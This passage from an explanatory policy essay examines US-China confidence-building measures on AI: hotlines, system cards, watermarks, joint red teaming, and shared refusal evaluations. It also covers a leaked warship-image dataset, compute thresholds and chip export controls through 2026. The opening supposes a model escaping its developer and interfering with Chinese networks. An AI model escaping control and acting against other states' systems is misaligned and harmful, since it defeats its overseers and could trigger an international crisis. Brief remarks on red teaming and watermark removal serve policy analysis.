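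Washington would also have little reason to send the alert. While the model stays inside the company, it does no harm to China, and a warning would reveal an American capability and weakness. If the model gets out and starts to interfere with Chinese networks, Beijing would notice and might take the interference for an attack, so Washington would want to explain quickly. The channel is therefore most likely to carry news of events that the other side can already see. Such messages would be useful in a crisis, but they would give neither government much early warning of dangers in the other's laboratories.

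### Would Beijing believe the explanation?

An attacker could also blame a malfunction. The 2024 follow-up by Shoker and colleagues offered system cards as a partial answer. These are published documents on an AI system's intended uses, limits and test results. A government that blamed a flaw for an incident would be more credible if a system card had disclosed the flaw beforehand.

Cards could also help outsiders interpret ambiguous events. In 2021, for example, a UN report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon that had been used in combat, but specialists disputed what the drone had done. Shoker and colleagues wanted cards for military systems to cover the risk that operators rely too much on the systems, and to be readable by people outside machine learning.

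Their main reservation was that outsiders struggle to check a card. It often describes the base model, while the public gets a version with further safety training, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. A government that planned a deniable attack could abuse prior disclosure by publishing a convenient flaw first, and even an honest disclosure shows an enemy where to strike. Disclosure is strongest when a rival can reproduce the flaw, which it can do with a public model but hardly with a secret military one.

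California's law also requires developers to publish information about each new frontier model, so part of this measure is no longer voluntary for companies that operate there. But the law doesn't tell governments about each other's military systems. For military systems, the proceedings suggest smaller disclosures, such as how a defence ministry tests and buys AI. The least revealing option is to name the officials who must approve a worrying capability, so that a rival would at least know whom to hold responsible.

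People also need a way to recognize forged messages. Developers can attach a record of origin and edits to an image or recording and use cryptography to bind the two together, following standards from an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. They can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself. In text, the pattern may be a set of word sequences that are unlikely in ordinary writing. In 2023 watermarks were easy to defeat. Paraphrasing could remove one from text, and ordinary image compression could remove some from pictures. A forger could also add a watermark to an authentic photograph to make it seem AI-generated.

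States may not want reliable labels, since some prefer technologies that make hostile acts hard to trace. Shoker and colleagues replied that a government can commit to marking its own diplomatic and security material without waiting for anyone else. This seems the most practical use of labels, because forgers can't be made to label their fakes, but a rival has reason to doubt an unsigned message from a government that always signs its genuine ones.

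### Testing together

Because the cards cannot be verified, the workshop proposed joint red teaming, in which outsiders question a model directly. This reveals how a model behaves without revealing how its developer built it, and most participants need little technical background. American companies tried a public version at DefCon, a hacker convention, in August 2023. But the outsiders test only the model their host provides, which may not be the one the host would use in a war. Shoker and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that even honest testing gives a partial view, because people cannot ask enough questions to reveal everything a large model can do.

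Table-top exercises avoid some of this difficulty because nobody has to hand over a model. Rivals could learn each other's emergency procedures and sensitivities, perhaps through unofficial talks between experts. The proceedings suggest the UN's disarmament research institute as a host for joint exercises and cite Locked Shields, a cyber exercise run by a NATO centre, which drew more than two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022. A NATO exercise is weak evidence that Americans and Chinese would take part in one together. The proceedings also acknowledge that even simulations are hard to organise when trust is low.

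The last of the six measures is for companies to share datasets and evaluations, particularly those that test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. This would help small companies that cannot afford large teams of outside experts. American export law restricts some information about weapons, so many companies test only with uncontrolled material. Refusals also cover only known dangers, so a model that discovered a new toxic compound might describe it freely. Shoker and colleagues therefore preferred to start sharing soon, while the data could still consist of public but hard-to-find facts.

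States may gain more from sharing test questions than from sharing results, because a government can privately run a published test on its own models and learn that it has the same problem as its rival without admitting it. In his November speech, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing planned to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models and testing them before release. They could begin such an exchange without either side giving the other access to its models.

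### What would persuade a state to join?

The central argument of the 2024 article is circular. Shoker and colleagues wrote that states will take part only if they interpret the risks in the same way, and proposed that states share test results to reach a common interpretation. But sharing results is itself a confidence-building measure, so it needs some of the agreement it is supposed to produce. States could start with public tests and unilateral steps, which don't depend on a rival's consent but reveal the least.

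Workshop participants also suggested rewarding states that accept monitoring, first with access to testing facilities and later with data and subsidies. They doubted that this would attract the United States or China, which already have plenty of data. Weaker states might suspect that the rules would make their disadvantage permanent. Two of the workshop's groups independently raised the idea of an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, though the proceedings call the analogy potentially problematic.

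The choice of forum involves a similar trade-off. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2024) observed that different actors had frequently invoked confidence-building measures in discussions of AI governance, and that a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons had put them on its timetable for March 2024. A UN group includes countries that build no advanced models but could suffer from a war in which others use them, while a channel between Washington and Beijing excludes them. But the expert group deals with weapons, so its subject doesn't cover a commercial model that misleads an intelligence analyst. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, can also move faster without the others.

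## Can governments observe or limit a rival's AI?

A government can study an uncooperative rival's AI from outside, or try to restrict what the rival can build. Walker studied both approaches in 2024 as second author of three papers led by Ritwik Gupta, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. The papers show that outsiders can learn a fair amount from what a rival publishes. They also argue that limits on chips and model size will not work, though events in 2026 suggest that chip controls can slow a rival more than the papers implied.

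The 2023 workshop had already raised doubts about such limits. Verifying an agreement requires something detectable, and software is easy to copy and hide. Governments have therefore concentrated on hardware, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Shoker and colleagues thought hardware controls would probably not be enough to prevent misuse. Better algorithms get more out of the same chip, users can adapt an existing model with a little extra training, and capable models are available to rent or download. Withholding technology also does not change how a state uses the technology it already has. But a control that fails to prevent misuse might still cause a useful delay.

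### Rebuilding a model from leaked data

In August 2023, researchers at Walker's lab found 608 labelled images on Roboflow, a website for sharing data used to train image-recognition software. The collection was called Zhousidun, or "Zeus's shield", a Chinese name for Aegis, the American naval combat system that the Vincennes carried. Most of the images showed American destroyers, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers. Academic researchers usually train software to find whole ships rather than their parts. The account name pointed to ShanghaiTech University. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) suspected that someone had published the images by accident.

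The researchers assumed that AI developers everywhere use much the same public software, so the differences between militaries' models increasingly come from their training data. An outsider who obtains a model's data can build an approximate copy. The researchers trained YOLOv8, a widely used program for detecting objects in images, on 557 of the pictures and tested it on the remaining 51. This test was too easy because both sets came from the same mixture of press photographs and Google Earth screenshots. The researchers therefore also built a computer-generated scene of a destroyer at sea and captured images of it from the angles that a small drone or a satellite might have.

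| Test images | Overall score (0 to 1) | Share of components found | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhousidun's own test set | 0.926 | not given | not given |
| Simulated ship, all angles | 0.45 | 26% | 87% |
| Simulated ship, from the side | 0.49 | 31% | 86% |
| Simulated ship, from nearly overhead | 0.34 | 18% | 92% |

The overall score, mean average precision, rises as a model finds more of the right objects and produces fewer false detections. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. On the simulated ship, the model missed about three-quarters of the radars and launchers, though most of its detections were correct. Gupta and colleagues concluded that no military was likely to field such a model. They thought a small number of real images could help turn it into a powerful detector, but they did not test this.

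The simulation is a rough guide at best. It included only one motionless ship in one sea state, and a model trained on photographs may do badly on computer graphics for reasons unrelated to real ships.

The larger limitation is that the researchers tested their own model, not a Chinese one. Nothing in the dataset shows that China's navy trained a model on these images, let alone put one on a drone. A navy would also have pictures from its own sensors. Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that the dataset's creator could have been a navy scientist, a university researcher or an undergraduate hoping to impress employers. They still wrote that Chinese naval planners were "likely using these capabilities" to characterise American ships, but the dataset cannot establish this. They also assumed that no state was likely to have better models than the public ones. If that is wrong, the test understates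 what a rival can do.

The result is therefore best treated as a minimum, since almost anyone could achieve it with public software and pictures from the web. It could calm an exaggerated fear about this particular leak, but it offers little evidence about secret data. The method also depends on a rival's carelessness, and a rival can learn from the published analysis what to keep private next time.

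### Why a size limit can miss a dangerous model

The ship detector shows why it is hard to regulate AI by size. The researchers trained it on ten Nvidia P100 chips, which were already old at the time, and no rule aimed at the largest AI systems would have covered it. Gupta, Walker and colleagues argue more generally in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) that a model's danger depends on its data as well as its size.

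Many AI rules are based on the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. According to estimates collected by Gupta and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations and Google's Gemini 1.5 about 5 × 10²⁵, which puts both above the European threshold and below the American one.

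Other rules are based on the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns. But a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons, as Gupta and colleagues pointed out, while a much smaller one with the right technical records might. A model can retrieve sensitive facts from its training data or from a database a user connects to it. It can also derive new information by combining facts that are harmless separately.

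Gupta and colleagues took their numbers mostly from published benchmarks. UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a test of outlining objects in pictures, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. (One caption puts the gap at 9.4 points, but these scores differ by 8.3.) On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, researchers raised accuracy from 81.8% to 84.4% in less than a year with models that needed 42% less computation. Gupta and colleagues also cited a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that beat the stronger GPT-3.5 at answering questions after its developers trained it to make better use of retrieved documents.

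These comparisons support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. None of them involves a dangerous task. UniLSeg is a specialized model that beat a general one at the task UniLSeg was built for, so it shows that a size limit can miss a narrow tool, not that small models generally match large ones. The ImageNet figures, 17.6 and 10.2 billion, count the operations needed to process a single image, whereas the legal thresholds count all the operations used in training. The paper also credits one technique with cutting training operations by 200%, which is impossible. The Llama example comes closest to supporting the paper's thesis, because better use of data improved a model of fixed size.

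Compute thresholds can also help regulators choose which models to examine first, because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Gupta and colleagues would instead have developers document their datasets and filter out dangerous material, and they would apply existing laws on personal and classified data. Their own analysis shows that this leaves gaps, since a user can supply sensitive data after release and a model can derive dangerous information from harmless facts. The approach is weaker still between rivals, because a foreign government has no reason to hand over the kind of dataset that a regulator can demand from a domestic company. Chips at least give governments something to observe or restrict, because they are physical objects that have to cross borders.

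### The case against chip controls

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argued that controlling those objects does not work either. Their case has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Chinese companies still get restricted chips, through stockpiles, illegal markets, subsidiaries and rented cloud computing.
2. They can also train leading models on weaker chips that the rules allow.
3. Better software keeps increasing what weaker chips can do.
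4. Chipmakers will keep designing products that fall just below any threshold, because the Chinese market is lucrative.
5. China's own chips are improving.
6. Further restrictions on hardware will therefore not be enough to limit China's progress in AI.

The evidence that companies get restricted chips came mainly from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Tencent disclosed using Nvidia's A100 chips for an image generator released in May 2024. A later paper on a video-game generator, apparently about a project Tencent had announced under another name, listed eight of the more advanced H100s. But Nvidia sold A100s in China before the controls began in 2022, so Tencent may have bought them legally, and eight H100s is very few. The disclosures show that Chinese researchers had access to these chips, but they don't show evasion on a large scale.

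The main example of training on weaker chips was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on Nvidia's H20, a chip that complied with the controls. The company built the model from specialised parts, stored numbers less precisely to save memory, and divided the work among many chips that exchanged data directly. The model was competitive with leading open models on several tests.

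An American company can use the same efficient software techniques on better chips, so the techniques don't by themselves remove the advantage of better hardware. But they make a fixed threshold less meaningful, because a chip below it can do more each year. The early rules also underestimated how far developers could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips, even inefficiently, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

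Gupta and colleagues also tried to work out which chips Tencent had used by reading its public training code. The code called a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, which ruled out its rival AMD. It also used a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation and a form of memory sharing that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. That left only a few modern products, but the researchers could not tell from the code whether Tencent had used a permitted H20 or a restricted A100 or H100, which is what an inspector would need to know. They had to rely on Tencent for that information, and Tencent had an obvious reason to say that it had followed the rules.

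### What happened when Washington closed a loophole

American policy has since loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described renting chips through the cloud as "a path of least resistance" around the controls. In May, Commerce issued guidance that the licence rules also covered Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, after questions about whether firms had bought advanced chips through them, Quartz (2026) reported.

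A rule on remote access followed on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or owned by a parent company there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

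A week later, unnamed sources described the expected effects in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Another developer, Z.AI, had missed a planned November release, and the new rule could delay the model until 2027.

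If these forecasts are right, chip controls are not futile. The forecasts also support the claim by Gupta and colleagues that Chinese companies relied on rented chips, since otherwise losing them would matter less. But they come from anonymous sources and concern a rule that was a week old, and Moonshot's depends on a complete cut-off. Z.AI's delay was also partly due to American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. That same week, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. This is the kind of software gain that the 2024 paper emphasised.

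Defenders of export controls can support them even if they only slow China down. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress in April 2026 to "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes" (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put China's possible lag at up to nine months. That could give the leading country time to fix security flaws before a rival has a model that can exploit them, though the delay helps little if nobody uses it. Chatham House, a London think tank, objected in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that chip controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI, but defenders can accept this and still want to delay it.

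The 2024 paper by Gupta and colleagues was less accurate about software. It wrongly judged that the United States was unlikely to control the spread of AI software, partly because of the technical and legal risks. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide until the department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Just Security. The day after the suspension, Z.AI released a model that anyone could download, according to Lawfare. The episode does support the paper's worry about technical risks.

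### Watching a rival and holding it back

Observation can build confidence when both sides accept it. Members of the Open Skies Treaty let each other's aircraft fly over their territory to collect data on military activity, so a government that is not preparing an attack can show the others that it isn't. Export controls are meant to keep a rival from getting all it wants, and Shoker and colleagues noted that they are not necessarily confidence-building measures.

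Restricting a rival's access to chips can also make its AI harder to observe. When the video-game generator reappeared in November 2024, the paper listed its H100s but no longer explicitly mentioned Tencent. The reason is unknown. But if companies learn that disclosing their chips invites new restrictions, they will publish less, and outsiders will lose the evidence that Gupta and colleagues relied on.

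Some observation exists only to help deny a rival computing power. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* defines verification as finding out whether someone has violated export controls, by checking where chips are, who uses them and for what. According to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the November rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. Washington learns more about Chinese computing this way without giving Beijing any reassurance in return.

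Similar technology could support an agreement between the two governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls export controls a "sturdy backbone" for curbing the spread of chips and proposes chips that shut down if moved to an unauthorised place. Under a treaty, chips that report their location could instead help each side show that it was keeping to a shared limit. The think tank IFP has recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Any such system would have to let inspectors confirm compliance without exposing military or commercial secrets.

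The two governments have kept talking despite chip controls. Commerce announced the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and on that trip he and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military operations. But Beijing can make a general promise like that much more easily than it could open its data centres to inspectors from a country that is trying to keep chips out of them.
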